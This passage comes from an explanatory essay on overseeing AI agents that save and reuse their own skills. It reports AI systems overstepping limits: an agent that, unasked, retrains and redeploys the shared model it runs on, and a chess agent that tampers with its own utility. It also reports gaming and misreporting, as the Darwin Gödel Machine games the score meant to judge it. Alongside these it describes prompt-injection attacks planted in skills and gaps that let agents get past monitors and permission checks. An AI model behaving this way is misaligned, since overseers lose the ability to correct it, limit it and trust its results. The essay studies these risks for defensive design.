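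The agent takes whichever action has the highest expected value, which can be written in simplified form as

value = E[ *u*(*h*₁) + γ*u*(*h*₂) + γ²*u*(*h*₃) + … ].

Here *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on are the histories after each further step, and *u* scores a history from 0 to 1. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less, and E is the average over what the agent believes may happen.

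Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if this calculation anticipates how a modification would change the agent's later behaviour and scores the resulting future with the agent's current utility function.

An agent that doesn't anticipate the change has no reason to avoid installing a bad policy, because it expects to go on acting as before. Judging a script only by the current task is a similar mistake, because it ignores the later sessions in which the script will run. An agent that instead scores the future with whatever utility function it will have by then has a reason to choose one that is easy to satisfy. In the paper's example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to set its utility to the maximum whatever happens in the game. The agent then only has to stop anyone from changing its utility function back.

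This result is about preserving the agent's goal and doesn't show that the goal is good. An agent whose only goal is to maximize the number of tasks it completes could meet both conditions and still keep the disk-clearing script, because losing someone's results doesn't lower that number. The theorem also applies to agents that choose optimally by an explicit formula. Language-model agents don't work this way, so they have no such formula that a reviewer could inspect to confirm that the conditions hold.

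Saving a skill may not count as self-modification in Everitt and colleagues' model. They treat ordinary learning as following a single policy, since a policy can take the whole history into account. An agent that saves skills by a fixed procedure is arguably doing the same. An agent that rewrites that procedure, or the rule for admitting skills, is closer to the case they analyse.

They also argue against relying entirely on outside control. A highly intelligent agent would be hard to stop from finding ways to modify itself, so they think it more robust to build agents that don't want to make harmful changes. That seems right as a long-term concern. But operators of current skill libraries can't check what an agent wants, though they can check who has permission to write to a folder, so an outside approver is worth having even if it won't be enough for every future system.

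### What independence requires

The approver's decision has to depend on things the agent can't alter. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, in some cases gamed the score meant to judge its changes, according to its developers. Keeping the evaluator outside the agent's reach prevents the most direct form of gaming, but an agent can still exploit a badly designed score. Some formal schemes also forbid an agent from certifying its own later versions.

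The records need the same protection. If an agent can rewrite a skill's lineage, it can erase a failed audit, and the next reviewer will see a clean history. *Agent Governance for Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2026), an unreviewed draft of a literature review, recommends keeping logs outside the agent's writable environment. It also recommends recording, for each change, the earlier version, the evidence that prompted the change, the test results, who authorised it and which version to restore if needed. The draft offers no experiment to support this, but the reasoning is sound for any record that people use to judge the agent.

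A separate approver can still share the agent's blind spots. In Hermes, for example, the built-in method starts a background review after a task, but the review isn't independent because the same model looks over the work and decides what to save as a skill. It can save skills even if the user didn't ask it to and the task failed. In one episode of SkillMisevo-Bench, this process wrote six skills that nobody checked. Five were unsafe, and the agent later did harm on all three new-session tasks.

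The value of a second reviewer depends on how often both make the same mistakes. Suppose one reviewer misses 10% of unsafe skills and another misses 20%. If their errors are independent, both miss only 2%. But if the second reviewer also misses every unsafe skill that the first misses, 10% still get through. Two copies of one model with slightly different instructions are probably closer to the second case. A person and a model are likely to differ more, though both could miss an unsafe step that looks like routine maintenance.

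### Holding a skill until a person approves it

Staging means keeping a candidate where the agent won't load it until someone approves it. In an earlier OpenClaw design, a proposed skill sat in a file named PROPOSAL.md, and the agent couldn't use it until approval turned it into a live SKILL.md file. The user could ask for revisions before approving it. Unlike a rule in the Self-Healing Harness's forward trials, a staged skill can't affect other work while it is still being evaluated.

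Approval should apply to one exact version of a skill, because an agent or another user could change the skill after review but before it goes live. In OpenClaw's staged design, according to the third-party guide *Skill Workshop*, a proposal to update a skill stored a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the live skill's contents. If the live skill changed before approval, the fingerprint no longer matched and the proposal became stale. OpenClaw also ran its security scanner again at approval.

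An unanswered request shouldn't count as consent. When OpenClaw required approval in July 2026 and nobody responded before the prompt expired, the proposal stayed pending and nothing changed. But the prompt showed the proposal's description, size and number of supporting files, not its full text. Someone deciding from the prompt alone would rely mostly on a description the agent may have written. For the Git hook, that description could truthfully mention syncing configuration and leave out the outside address.

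The user who set the task is not always the right person to approve the code. In the Git hook example, the user had asked the agent to save the hook as the standard convention, so they would have approved it, whether out of malice or haste. The user's approval may be enough for a private library, since the user bears most of the risk. If a team shares the library, someone who didn't request the skill should review it, much as many software teams have a second developer review each change.

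### How much a reviewer can handle

Requiring approval for everything gives reviewers a lot to read. OpenClaw treats a skill as oversized once its main text passes 12 KB, or about 2,000 words. At 250 words a minute, reading 50 skills of that length would take nearly seven hours, not counting time spent reading scripts or working out how the skills might interact. *Agent Governance* argues that approval becomes less effective when people see too many alerts or approve requests out of habit. This is plausible, but the draft gives no measurements for people reviewing agent-written skills.

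A model could read the code first and pass only suspicious candidates to a person. Mao and colleagues compared one of their judging models, Kimi-K2, with three human annotators on about 100 saved skills. The published rates imply that Kimi-K2 missed 5 of the roughly 40 skills that most annotators considered unsafe, and flagged 4 of the roughly 60 that most considered safe.

Those error rates would be a problem in a library where unsafe candidates are rare. If 20 out of 1,000 candidates were unsafe, the model would flag 17 or 18 of them along with about 65 safe ones, so nearly four out of five warnings would be false. A reviewer who learns this may start to dismiss the real warnings. The sample deliberately included borderline skills, so the model may make fewer mistakes on routine work, but false alarms will still tend to outnumber real ones when unsafe candidates are rare.

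People don't always agree on what counts as harm either. When the same annotators labelled agent runs, any two of them agreed about 94% of the time on average. They could see what had happened in each run, whereas someone reviewing a new skill has the harder job of predicting what it will do on future tasks.

Fixed rules can take over some of this work. A scanner can consistently reject files that contain a password, at almost no cost, but it has to cover every route by which a skill can enter the library. In *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, Lin and colleagues found that Hermes's security scanner blocked only 1 of 40 harmful items on the self-evolution path, the route by which the agent saves what it has learned. They attribute this to poor coverage of that path. They also report that all 40 items persisted, which is hard to reconcile with one having been blocked. The researchers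 designed the items as attacks, so the result doesn't indicate how well the scanner handles ordinary skills, but it does show that installing a scanner doesn't guarantee that the library is protected.

It would be sensible to have rules reject clear violations automatically and have people review only the skills that delete files, send data out, handle secrets or go into a shared library. A skill that formats a table could be accepted without human review. But the system has to classify each skill before anyone has reviewed it, and it shouldn't do so on the agent's description alone.

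### What current products ask before saving

According to OpenClaw's current documentation, *Skill Workshop*, OpenClaw by default immediately applies every change an agent makes to its learned skills, without asking the user. It saves the previous version first so that the user can undo the change. An optional setting makes background reviews save drafts instead, which have no effect until the user approves them. Each agent can have up to 50 drafts waiting, and at that limit background reviews save nothing new. The setting doesn't cover skills that the user asks the agent to save during a conversation.

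OpenClaw has changed its default approval setting several times. In May 2026, when the feature was experimental, OpenClaw recommended starting with human approval and reserved automatic saving for trusted personal set-ups. In the June version of *Skill Workshop*, an approval prompt appeared by default before an agent applied its own proposal. By mid-July, agents could apply proposals without a prompt unless the user changed a setting. According to the third-party guide, the stable release of early October let background reviews edit skills directly without saving a backup, and the next test release removed the proposal system. The current drafts restore part of that system.

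These changes make saving more convenient, and the return of saved versions improves on the October release. But undoing a change only helps once someone has noticed a problem.

Users who turn on drafts can review them in the control panel or in a chat. The control panel shows the proposed text and marks the differences if the draft would replace an existing skill. In a chat, the agent reads the waiting drafts, suggests which to keep and asks before saving anything. The chat is quicker, but the agent describing the drafts is the one that wrote them, so the control panel is better for risky drafts.

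OpenClaw also refuses to save a skill if its scanner makes a critical finding, such as a password written in the text. The Git hook contains an instruction to send a file of passwords but no password itself, so this check wouldn't stop it, though other rules might. OpenClaw checks meaning more strictly when it shortens a long skill. A separate call to the agent's model compares the old and new text rule by rule, and OpenClaw keeps the old version if problems remain after one repair. SafeEvolve, by contrast, accepts the candidate after a failed repair. OpenClaw's documentation doesn't describe a similar comparison with the user's original purpose when an agent saves a new skill.

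Hermes has an optional approval gate for skills that the agent saves. Nous Research's *Skills System* describes the gate as applying "if you have it on", which leaves unclear whether it is on by default. Gemini CLI, one of the products surveyed by Zhou and colleagues, waits for approval, as mentioned earlier.

It is less clear whether Claude Code and Codex ask before saving a skill that the agent has written. Claude Code writes notes unprompted, but these are different from skills. In SkillMisevo-Bench, both agents used saving methods that the researchers had attached, so the results don't show whether the products themselves ask.

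When a product doesn't ask for approval, users rely on being told afterwards. OpenClaw displays a notice in its control panel when a background review changes a skill, but notices in messaging channels are off by default. Someone who uses the agent only through a messaging app could have a new skill in the library without knowing it.

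## Limits on what a stored tool may do

Once a reviewer approves the disk-clearing script, later sessions can load it, but the approval doesn't determine what the script can access when it runs. In *Beyond Maliciousness*, a study of skills offered in online marketplaces, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out that installing a skill lets it direct the agent but gives it no access that the session lacked. It works with the files, network connections and passwords the session already has. The same script is therefore fairly safe in a session confined to one temporary folder, but dangerous in one that runs from an administrator's account.

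Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, distinguish an agent's competence, meaning what it can work out, from its authority. A good script adds to the agent's competence, which may be a reason to store the script, but an agent doesn't need new authority just because it has become better at using the authority it has.

### What to limit

Authority has several dimensions, and a skill can be safe in one and unsafe in another. The limits in this table would suit the disk-clearing script, though the numbers are only illustrative.

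| Dimension | Limit for the disk-clearing script | Mistake it would contain |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Files inside one named folder | Deleting someone's results in another folder |
| Tools | Listing and deleting files, with no general command line | A later edit that adds a download or an upload |
| Network | No connections | Sending the contents of files off the machine |
| Spending | At most 500 deletions per run | A faulty date filter that selects every file |
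| Users and projects | The test machines of the team that approved it | Running where "output" means something else |
| Lifetime | 90 days, then a new decision | Running after the team has changed how it names folders |
| Changes to the agent | No writing to skills, settings or the model | Removing any of the other limits |

A tool's budget can limit money, computing time or the number of actions. Zhang and Zhang give each grant of authority a budget of protected actions, meaning those whose effects the system guards, such as changing a file or contacting a server. They count actions instead of setting a deadline, though they note that a system could do both.

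The limit on users and projects matters most when several people share an agent. Suppose one employee saves a skill that reads payroll files, and a colleague who has no right to see those files asks the agent a question that loads the skill. If the agent's own account can open the files, the colleague gets the answer. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program with broad access that acts for someone who lacks it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking authority at every tool call, because the person who makes a request, the model that chooses an action and the software that holds the password may all be different. The check has to establish whom the agent is opening the payroll files for, as well as whether its password is valid.

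### A field that looks like a limit

Many skill files begin with a block of settings that can include a field called "allowed-tools". As Pandey and colleagues explain, this field pre-approves the listed tools but doesn't restrict the others, despite its name. In Claude Code, the listed tools run without a confirmation prompt, and the agent can still call every other tool. A version of the disk-clearing skill that listed only a file-reading tool could still delete files, subject to whatever prompts the session normally shows.

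This is more worrying when the agent writes the skill. If the harness applies the allowed-tools list in skills that the agent has saved, the agent can add the command line to that list and so remove the prompt that would have let a person stop a command. A reviewer should therefore treat the list as a request to use those tools without a prompt.

Pandey and colleagues scanned 6,309 marketplace listings, of which 6,061 had readable settings and 770 filled in the field. They compared each list with what a language model inferred from the skill's files. The list left out something the skill could do in 457 cases (59%) and included something the skill didn't appear to need in 304 (39%). Some lists did both, and only 166 (22%) matched. An omission mainly misleads the reviewer, since the prompts for the missing tool stay on. An unnecessary entry removes a prompt for no benefit. The field also has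 no way to name access to passwords or environment settings, the access that made the Git hook dangerous.

The percentages are uncertain because Metano Labs, where three of the paper's five authors work, built and runs the scanner, and no third party has evaluated it. The finding that the field doesn't confine a skill is more certain because it rests on the field's published definition, not on the scanner.

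### SkillGuard's permission manifest

*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list that restricts what a tool may do. The idea comes from Android, where every app comes with a manifest of the permissions it requests, and the operating system enforces it. A SkillGuard manifest has entries for permissions such as reading files or posting to the web. Each entry has an effect (allow, ask the user or deny) and may have constraints, such as "only inside the working folder".

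SkillGuard runs as a hook in the harness, so it acts before each tool call, regardless of the model's output. It translates the call into one of its standard permissions and looks for a matching entry. If the user approves an action for the rest of the session, the entry's original constraints still apply. Command-line calls are harder to classify because one command can read files, install software and contact a server. A separate model with read-only access therefore examines the command and any script it runs to determine which permissions they need. If that analysis fails, SkillGuard blocks the command.

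To test this, Pan and colleagues used 50 attacks from SkillInject, a benchmark that inserts malicious instructions into ordinary skills. In one, a skill for editing Word documents gained a plausible extra step that ran a "backup" script, which uploaded the document to an attacker's server. SkillGuard blocked the script because the skill's manifest didn't include posting to the web. Each attack had an obvious version and one that blended into the skill's text, and the researchers ran both on three agents.

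| Agent and model | Blended attacks that succeeded (of 50) | Obvious attacks that succeeded (of 50) | Legitimate tasks completed | Mean running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39 → 27 | 28 → 18 | 39 → 39 of 42 | 258 → 343 s |
| Codex, GPT-5.4-mini | 12 → 3 | 24 → 7 | 40 → 32 of 41 | 190 → 365 s |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 → 1 | 3 → 2 | 29 → 29 of 41 | 338 → 193 s |

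Across the three agents, successful attacks fell from 53 to 31 of 150 in the blended version and from 55 to 27 in the obvious one. Token use, a measure of how much text the models process, rose by 24.7% on average. Pan and colleagues call the loss of legitimate work on Codex slight, but losing eight of 41 tasks is a lot for a developer who depends on the agent. They approved every request that a manifest listed, but real users might refuse some, which could stop more attacks.

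The bigger uncertainty for agent-written skills is who writes the manifest. In this experiment, two researchers wrote each manifest after studying the clean version of the skill, so it left out any permission that only the attack needed. A newly written skill has no clean version to study. If the agent also wrote the manifest for the Git hook, the manifest would presumably include permission to post to the web, and SkillGuard would let the passwords through. Someone other than the agent would have to derive the manifest from the skill's purpose.

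Even a well-written manifest does not catch harm done with permissions the skill needs. In one attack, an email skill was told to forward the whole inbox to an outside address, which takes the same permissions as sending an ordinary message. In another, the agent was told to replace politically sensitive words in a document it was already editing. Pan and colleagues suggest limiting each skill's network access to named domains. That would block uploads to unfamiliar servers, but it might not stop the forwarding if the messages went through the skill's usual email service, and it would not prevent the edits. The disk-clearing script has the same problem because it needs permission to delete, so the protection has to come from limiting which folder it can touch.

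### Permissions that depend on the task

A manifest gives a skill the same permissions for every task. Sending a report to a team server is fine if the user asked for that, and wrong if the user asked only for a summary on their own machine. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScope*, therefore judge each action against a particular request. For an action *a* and a request *p*, their rule is

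excessive(*a*, *p*) = sensitive(*a*) and [not authorised(*a*, *p*) or unnecessary(*a*, *p*)].

Sensitive actions include reading private data, sending data out, running commands and making lasting changes. An action is unnecessary if the agent can do what the user asked without it. One real skill that tracked hours of focused work also told the agent to send its report to an outside Telegram account, along with the computer's identifiers and command history. A user who asks to see last week's chart hasn't authorised any of that, and the agent can show the chart without sending anything to that account.

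SkillScope, the tool that applies this rule, maps a skill's instructions and code into a graph of actions. A model picks out actions that seem not to fit the skill's stated purpose and writes requests that should lead an agent to perform them. SkillScope then runs each request twice in a sandbox, once with the action and once without it. A model judges whether the request authorised the action and whether the task still succeeded without it.

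Human annotators labelled 200 skills, half of which took excessive actions. SkillScope found 95 of those 100 and wrongly flagged 6 of the others. It also confirmed excessive actions in 6,590 of 68,312 marketplace skills, or 9.6%. A skill can serve a legitimate purpose and still take excessive actions, so this isn't a count of malicious skills. The most common source was the written instructions, which were involved in 5,541 of these skills, while code was involved in 1,498.

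Read literally, the rule can count safety steps as unnecessary. Suppose the disk-clearing script copies old files to a backup before deleting them. The user asked only for free space, and the script can free it without the copy, so the backup is unnecessary under the definition. A developer who uses such a rule on saved skills should exempt steps that exist to make another action reversible.

SkillScope rewrites a skill so that the agent performs an excessive action only when the request calls for it, rather than deleting the action. In tests on the 95 problem skills, this cut the number of excessive actions, counted separately for each task, from 472 to 54. The agents still completed all 249 legitimate tasks, compared with 144 when the researchers removed the actions. These appear to be the same tasks that SkillScope had used to work out the conditions, so new requests might produce more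 errors. Analysis and rewriting used about 47,000 tokens per skill. A marketplace can do this once for each published version, but an agent that keeps revising its skills would have to do it repeatedly.

The new conditions are sentences in the skill file, so they work only if the model reads and follows them. Wu and colleagues found that agents sometimes missed them among other complex instructions. SkillGuard's checks run outside the model, so the model can't skip them, but they can't distinguish between tasks. A harness could combine the two by using an analysis like SkillScope's to choose a session's permissions and a hook like SkillGuard's to enforce them.

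### Permitted steps and forbidden combinations

One might expect that an agent which builds new skills only from approved tools can't exceed its original scope. Zhang and Zhang prove a version of this claim. In their model, a person sets an authority ceiling, an upper limit on authority that the agent's own performance cannot raise, and a monitor outside the agent's control checks every protected action. The proof is a chain in which each set contains the one before it:

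actual effects ⊆ requested effects ⊆ active authority ⊆ ceiling.

However many skills the agent writes or combines, no single effect falls outside the ceiling.

But the guarantee covers each effect separately. If the ceiling includes reading payroll files and sending email, an agent can read the salaries and email them to a stranger without exceeding it. Zhang and Zhang acknowledge that their theorem doesn't limit where information flows. The claim about approved tools therefore holds for individual effects, but not for what an agent can achieve by combining them.

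The conditions for such a leak are fairly common. Pandey and colleagues found 628 listings, about 10% of their sample, that combined access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. They found that leaks were possible but did not observe any. In a skill library, these conditions can also be split across separate skills, as in the earlier example of diagnostic details posted to a public website. SkillGuard may not prevent this, because it checks actions against one list of permissions for the whole session. If one loaded skill is allowed to read private files and another is allowed to post to the web, the session can do both.

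Reviewing every combination beforehand is impractical, because a library of 100 skills contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Tracking the data while the agent works makes more sense. For instance, once a session has opened a payroll file, the harness could block any message to an outside address until a person approves it. That would also interrupt some legitimate work, such as sending an accountant the file they need. Surapani and colleagues list run-time enforcement and limits on aggregation as the main unresolved gaps in agent authorisation, so developers are unlikely to find a finished solution.

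The first step in the chain can also fail if a tool does more than the monitor accounts for. In Zhang and Zhang's example, an agent may run tests but has no network access. The harness then loads a new network service without updating the monitor, and the agent runs the usual tests but sends their output to that service. The monitor detects only a permitted local test and approves it, even though data is leaving the machine. This can happen any number of times.

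### Whether good performance can earn wider authority

Some guidance for companies recommends an autonomy ladder, on which an agent gains authority as it shows that it performs well. Zhang and Zhang cite versions from Amazon Web Services and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. This is practical because a permanent narrow limit stops useful work or produces so many prompts that people approve them without reading, while a broad limit from the start gives an untested agent more authority than it needs. For example, the disk-clearing script might at first only list files, then be allowed to delete them after a person has found 50 of its lists correct.

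Zhang and Zhang object to ladders on which good performance can raise the agent's final limit. The agent often produces the evidence for its own promotion by passing tests and completing tasks, so it partly controls whether it is promoted. Skill at ordinary work is also weak evidence that the agent can resist a malicious instruction hidden in a web page. An attacker who controlled the agent could make it behave well until it gained the access the attacker wanted. Zhang and Zhang conclude that a ladder guarantees no more safety than the highest rung the agent can reach through its own conduct, whatever rung it is on now.

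Even an honest record may be weaker evidence than it looks. By the earlier calculation for clean trials, 50 correct lists rule out only error rates above about 6%, and only for folders like those in the trials. They give no direct evidence of what happens when the script deletes files on a live system.

Zhang and Zhang do accept gradual widening beneath a fixed ceiling. At each moment, the authority in force is

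active authority = proposed authority ∩ ceiling,

where ∩ keeps only what the two sets share. The agent can give up authority freely. It can regain or extend it if it meets conditions set in the original grant, but only a person can raise the ceiling. For the disk-clearing script, the ceiling might allow deletion in temporary folders on test machines. A good record could move the script from listing to deleting there, and no record would let it delete anything elsewhere.

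If the agent can produce the evidence for every promotion itself, the only security guarantee is that its permissions won't exceed the ceiling, though starting with fewer permissions reduces the damage from honest mistakes. A tighter guarantee requires evidence that the agent can't produce, such as a test run by someone else or a second person's signature. Zhang and Zhang also recommend withdrawing permissions that the agent hasn't used for a while, because otherwise its permissions rise to the ceiling as evidence accumulates and stay there.

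They argue from definitions and proofs and report no experiment. They propose a study to measure how often old grants survive a change, how often the changed agent then exceeds its original limits, how often harmless changes stop the agent, and how often users have to approve again. They do not offer a general method for choosing the ceiling, and they leave open how several successors of one agent should share its authority.

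The fixed ceiling seems the better default for skills that can do irreversible damage, because it still applies if the evidence turns out to be wrong. But it works only if people treat each request to raise the ceiling as a new decision. If a manager approves every increase because the agent's record looks good, the company is back to using an autonomy ladder.

### When an old permission should lapse

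An agent that saves skills may differ a good deal from the agent to which someone granted authority. Zhang and Zhang therefore attach to each grant a list of the kinds of change that it can survive, which they call a transition envelope. Any other change suspends the grant before the next protected action, even if that action would stay below the ceiling. They describe six kinds of change that may make a grant out of date:

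| What changed | Example with the disk-clearing script | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| The model, instructions, memory or skills | The agent moves to a new model, which decides differently when to run the script | Re-examine the agent and continue only if the grant anticipated such a change |
| Tools or access | The test machine gains a connection to shared storage | Work out again what the script can reach, then narrow its authority or request a new grant |
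| Delegation | The agent hands the clean-up to a second agent | Give the second agent only what its part of the task needs |
| Phase of the task | Work moves from test machines to a live system | Require separate authority for each phase |
| Trusted content | Text from a web page becomes part of the agent's saved instructions | Track where it came from and review it before any high-impact action |
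| Enforcement | Someone switches off the log or the confirmation prompts | Stop until someone outside the agent has approved the change |

A simpler method would hash the agent's whole state and cancel the grant when the hash changes. This would detect every change to the files it covers, but correcting a spelling mistake in a saved note would cancel the grant, just as adding a network tool would. An agent that saved something after every task would need new approval each time.

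A hash works better for a single approved script, which should rarely change, but it doesn't cover software that the script downloads when it runs. Pandey and colleagues found that 2,830 of the 2,871 marketplace listings that named such dependencies left at least one without a fixed version. The publisher of that dependency could change what the skill does without changing the skill's hash.

Another method cancels the grant only when the agent's list of tools changes, so correcting a note doesn't cancel it, but neither do some important changes. For example, a tool can keep its name while the service behind it starts doing something new. A coding agent can also move from testing a change on its own machine to publishing it for everyone, with the same model, skills and tools. Publishing has different consequences from testing, so Zhang and Zhang count the phase of the task as part of what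 the user authorised.

Their envelope avoids both problems if someone can sort changes into the right kinds, which is difficult because changes that are acceptable one by one can be dangerous together. In their example, a new dependency and a later edit to a settings file together open a route to the network. They call this the main open problem in their model. Until someone solves it, the monitor also has to recalculate, before each protected action, what the agent can reach.

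### Tying credentials to the current configuration

Cancelling a grant has little effect if the agent still holds a working password. Capability attestation addresses this by tying credentials to the agent's current configuration. In a typical design, a trusted component outside the agent records the tools and settings in use and signs the record. Other services accept the agent's credential only while the signed record matches a configuration they have approved. Zhang and Zhang cite one such scheme, *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026), which invalidates an agent's certificate when its list of tools changes.

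An attestation covers only what the trusted component measures. If it measures the list of tools, it misses any change that the list doesn't show. If another company hosts the agent's model, that company may update it without telling anyone. A signature establishes what is running but doesn't show that it is safe. Pandey and colleagues propose that an independent assessor sign a profile of what each version of a skill can do. They haven't built such a system, and they warn that the assessor could overlook a capability.

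Attestation would still be useful with an authority ceiling. An agent can't sign the record itself, so a valid signature is outside evidence that could justify letting a skill delete files rather than only list them.

### When the agent can replace its own model

Changes to the agent itself, the last dimension of scope, need their own limit because they can undo the other limits. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026), from the AI security company Irregular, describes an experiment that shows this. One open-weights model (a model whose weights anyone can download and alter) powered both a coding agent and an application that the agent maintained. The application translated plain requests into an invented query language, and at first it got none of the test queries right.

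The researchers told the agent that users were getting incorrect results and asked it to make the application handle their queries correctly. The agent concluded that the shared model was the problem. Although nobody had asked it to train, alter or deploy a model, it trained the shared model further and deployed the new version, which replaced the model used by the application and by the agent's own future sessions.

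Whether agents chose this repair depended strongly on their abilities and surroundings. They were more likely to propose training when they had access to the model's weights and to training tools, and less likely when there was a clear fix in the application's own code. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, but they were less reliable at completing the whole replacement. Irregular gave the agent everything it needed to make the change, including a route to deployment. The experiment therefore shows that an ordinary maintenance request can lead to self-replacement, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in normal business use.

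In one demonstration, the researchers' retrained replacement model absorbed sensitive information and could later reproduce it without access to the original source. In another, the training removed a refusal that the model had learned. Both changes reached every service and coding agent that used the shared model, including those unconnected to the faulty application.

Many of the limits described above might have missed this. Reading weights, running a training program and deploying an update can all be legitimate engineering work, and the agent could do all three without changing its list of tools. SkillGuard lists permission settings as a separate protected object but not model weights, so it would probably classify replacing the weights as writing files and restarting a program. The repair would pass a test of the application alone if the translations improved. If the agent then saved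 the repair as a skill, later sessions might retrain the model whenever an application gave wrong answers.

Irregular recommends that operators decide whether a task's scope includes altering the model, and decide separately how to evaluate and approve the resulting model. The simplest technical limit is to let a maintenance session read the weights but not write to them. If the job requires training, the agent could train a copy, and deploying that copy could require approval from an account the agent can't use. Running the agent and the application on separate copies of the model would also keep a repair to one from altering the other. The permission manifests and the monitor should also be outside the agent's reach, for the same reason as the admission gate.

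## Re-testing, withdrawal and rollback

The evidence used to admit a skill can go out of date. If a team starts keeping its results in a folder named "output", the disk-clearing script becomes dangerous there even though its code hasn't changed. Zhou and colleagues therefore argue that admission should stay provisional, so that operators can revise, quarantine or retire an active skill as new evidence arrives.

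### What changes after admission

Many skills rely on outside services and software packages that other people maintain. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes SkillGuard, a tool that checks whether these have changed. It is unrelated to the permission checker of the same name. The tool reads a skill's text and extracts a contract, which lists the facts about the skill's surroundings that it depends on. The contract would include a package version that the skill installs, but not one that the text only mentions in passing.

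In 599 cases where nothing relevant had changed, the tool produced no false positives. Automated probes without a contract produced 40% false positives. Where a relevant change had broken a skill, the tool caught it 76% of the time with the best model. It also can't check assumptions that aren't in the text, such as the disk script's assumption about what an "output" folder holds.

Agents are not yet reliable at repairing outdated skills either. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites a benchmark of 105 software releases, each of which left some skills out of date. The best of six agents scored 69.7% at updating those skills, on a measure that penalises both missed and mistaken updates. GitHub Copilot takes a simpler approach. According to Zhou and colleagues, it checks each fact it has saved about a repository against the current code before using it, and retires facts that go unused.

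A skill's value also depends on the model that uses it. *Beyond Gain* (2026), a paper on when to retire skills, cites an evaluation in which the gain from skills shrank as models got stronger. A gain of zero can mean that the model no longer needs the skill, because the agent passes the task with or without it, or that the skill doesn't work, because the agent fails either way.

One method cited in the paper considers a model to have nearly absorbed a skill if the agent succeeds at least 60% of the time with the skill and keeps at least 85% of that success rate without it. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks with a skill and 70% without it would qualify, since 70 is 87.5% of 80. But a new model can make a skill more dangerous, for example by running the disk script where the old model would have asked first, and measuring how much the skill improves success wouldn't show that.

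The rest of the library changes as well. *SkillOps* (2026) uses "skill technical debt" for defects that may not break any single skill but harm later retrieval or make skills fail in combination. For example, if two skills have nearly the same description, the agent may retrieve the wrong one. On ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, an agent using the paper's maintenance method succeeded 79.5% of the time, 8.8 percentage points more than the strongest alternative. The method follows fixed rules and needs almost no model calls, so an operator could run it often.

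It therefore makes sense to re-test a skill when the services it uses change, when the agent moves to a new model, or when someone edits a skill that it calls. The Self-Healing Harness's whole-set re-test covers some interactions between saved rules, but changes to the services or the model need separate triggers.

### Retiring skills that don't help

Voyager never removed anything from its library. Zhang, Cui and colleagues, in *Library Drift* (2026), argue that a library that only grows can stop being useful. The agent retrieves skills that are less relevant, loads some that don't apply, and stops improving. To detect this before the final scores fall, they keep a log that the system can add to but not alter. For each skill, it records a score for what the skill contributed, a verdict on whether the skill was responsible for a result, and how often the retrieval system selects it.

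Their remedy retires skills with poor results, caps the number of active skills and gives the agent guidance on writing new ones. They ran it for 100 rounds on 100 hard problems from MBPP+, a set of short programming exercises. The agent's first-attempt success rate on held-out problems rose from 0.258 to an average of 0.584 in the later rounds. When they did not load skills into the prompt, the rate rose by only 0.002, so the improvement came through the library and not from repetition alone.

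The rise also reflects the benefit of writing good skills in the first place, so it doesn't measure retirement alone. A version that retired skills too early did slightly worse than the baseline, by 0.019. The loss is small, but it is what one would expect if a skill needs several uses before its record means much. (Zhang and colleagues quote the SkillsBench result for self-written skills as no gain, not the small loss that Jiang and colleagues quote.)

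*SpatialCraft* (2026), which describes an agent for spatial reasoning, gives a precise retirement rule. The agent attempts each task several times, and the system compares the average reward of the attempts that used a skill with that of the attempts that didn't. The skill's score is

score = *S* / (λ + *n*),

where *n* is the number of such comparisons, *S* is the sum of the differences, and the constant λ pulls the score towards zero when there is little evidence. With λ = 2, a skill that gained 0.3 in each of two comparisons scores 0.15, while one that gained 0.3 in each of twenty scores 0.27. Once a skill has enough comparisons, the system removes it if its score is zero or below. It also removes near-duplicates and, if the library is still too large, the skills with the lowest scores.

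The agent chooses when to use a skill, so the comparison isn't a randomised experiment. If it uses a recovery procedure only when an attempt is already going badly, those attempts will probably score worse than the others, however good the procedure is. A cap adds to the problem, because an agent may need its procedure for restoring deleted files only once a year, and the rest of the time it will look like one of the least useful skills in the library. An operator who retires skills by contribution should exempt such safeguards.

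A system can retire a skill without deleting it. *Selm* (2026) describes a system that moves low-confidence skills to a "graveyard", which retrieval ignores. Keeping retired skills preserves evidence that someone may need later. In one run on spreadsheet tasks, adding five skills left accuracy on the selection tasks at 17.5%. In the next round, the system added two skills and downgraded four, and accuracy rose to 30.0%. This run doesn't separate the effects of the additions and downgrades, but it shows that more skills don't always help.

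### Losing old abilities

In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) study whether an agent that adapts to new tasks stays good at old ones. In one experiment, they built a workflow (the saved sequence of steps and prompts that an agent follows) for simple customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, then let two copies evolve on complex tasks. One copy evolved freely, while the other received reminders of the original workflow's aims, output rules and ways of avoiding failure.

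| Model that rewrote the workflow | Simple tasks, free | Simple tasks, with reminders | Complex tasks, free | Complex tasks, with reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 41.8% | 52.8% | 23.9% | 33.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 46.8% | 55.7% | 22.8% | 26.7% |

The reminders helped on average with both old and new tasks, so preserving old behaviour had no visible downside. Free evolution tended to add one validation step after another. Each step made sense for some complex task, but together they rejected acceptable actions and ended tasks that the agent could have rescued.

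These figures compare the two copies after both had changed, so they don't show how far either fell from the original workflow. The samples also seem small. The GPT-5.1 percentages are consistent with 14 airline, 30 retail and 24 telecom tasks. If those are the counts, the 11-point gap on simple tasks is a difference of eight tasks out of 68.

Yu and colleagues also describe this kind of loss in a skill library of limited size. When the tasks moved from geometry to number theory, new skills overwrote geometry skills that had been useful. Merging related skills instead of replacing them preserved more of the old ability.

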